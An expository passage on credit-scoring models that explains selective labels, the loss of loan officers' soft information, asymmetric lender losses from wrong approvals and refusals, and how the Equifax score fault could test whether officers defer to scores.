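Suppose loan officers once turned away applicants who scored 620 but seemed likely to lose their jobs, and 10% of the applicants they approved at that score defaulted. A model trained on those loans would predict a 10% default rate for a score of 620. If officers later stop asking about jobs, the applicants they used to reject will get loans, and the default rate might rise to 15%. The model would still predict 10%, which would then be too low even though the score, the formula and the file are all correct.

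Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a model to mortgage records from the earlier years, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and found that it predicted too few defaults in the later years, especially for borrowers about whom soft information mattered most. Falling house prices also contributed to the defaults of the financial crisis, so the decline in screening explains only part of them.

The model had always depended on loan officers' judgement, and it failed as they stopped exercising it. The officers could have noticed that they were asking fewer questions, but the investors who relied on the models had no such warning until borrowers stopped paying. The harm came from trusting a model too much, though the mistake was not a reviewer accepting bad advice on an application.

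### The errors that lenders find

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals can lead to losses of similar size that look very different in a lender's accounts. With the same gain of 100 per repaid loan and loss of 600 per default, if a faulty score pushes 1,000 applicants with a 20% risk of default above the cut-off, the lender loses an average of 40 on each, or 40,000 in total. About 200 of them default, and the lender will look for the cause.

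Now suppose the fault pushes 1,000 applicants with a 10% risk of default below the cut-off. About 900 of them would have repaid. The lender would have earned an average of 30 per loan across all 1,000, so it forgoes 30,000. Because of the selective-labels problem, its records show only 1,000 refusals with low scores.

A refused applicant who asks for the reasons may have a better chance of finding the error. If a lender told a woman in April 2022 that her accounts were too new, when she had opened the first one in 2005, she would have good grounds to complain. But an applicant who received a vaguer reason, or assumed the computer was right, might have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. The original lender could not refund that applicant by adjusting a rate, because it had not made the loan.

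### Harm from the score and harm from deference

The refunds after the Equifax fault show that wrong scores cost some borrowers money, and the Coots audit shows that women on one platform paid more than their risk justified. Neither shows that the harm happened because a human reviewer deferred to the score. To show that, a researcher would need to know that a reviewer had evidence against the score, followed the score anyway, and would have decided differently without it.

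Lenders could still use the Equifax fault to test whether loan officers compensate for wrong scores, because the company later supplied corrected ones. A lender could compare two groups of applicants whose scores all appeared as 640, which was correct for one group but should have been 690 for the other. If officers approved 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, they were using other information to make up for some of the error. If they approved 40% of both, their review had not corrected for it.

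Even the second result would not prove automation bias, because the officers might have had no information that distinguished the groups. The lender would also need to check whether the files contained clues, such as a much higher score from another bureau, and whether officers had opened those files.
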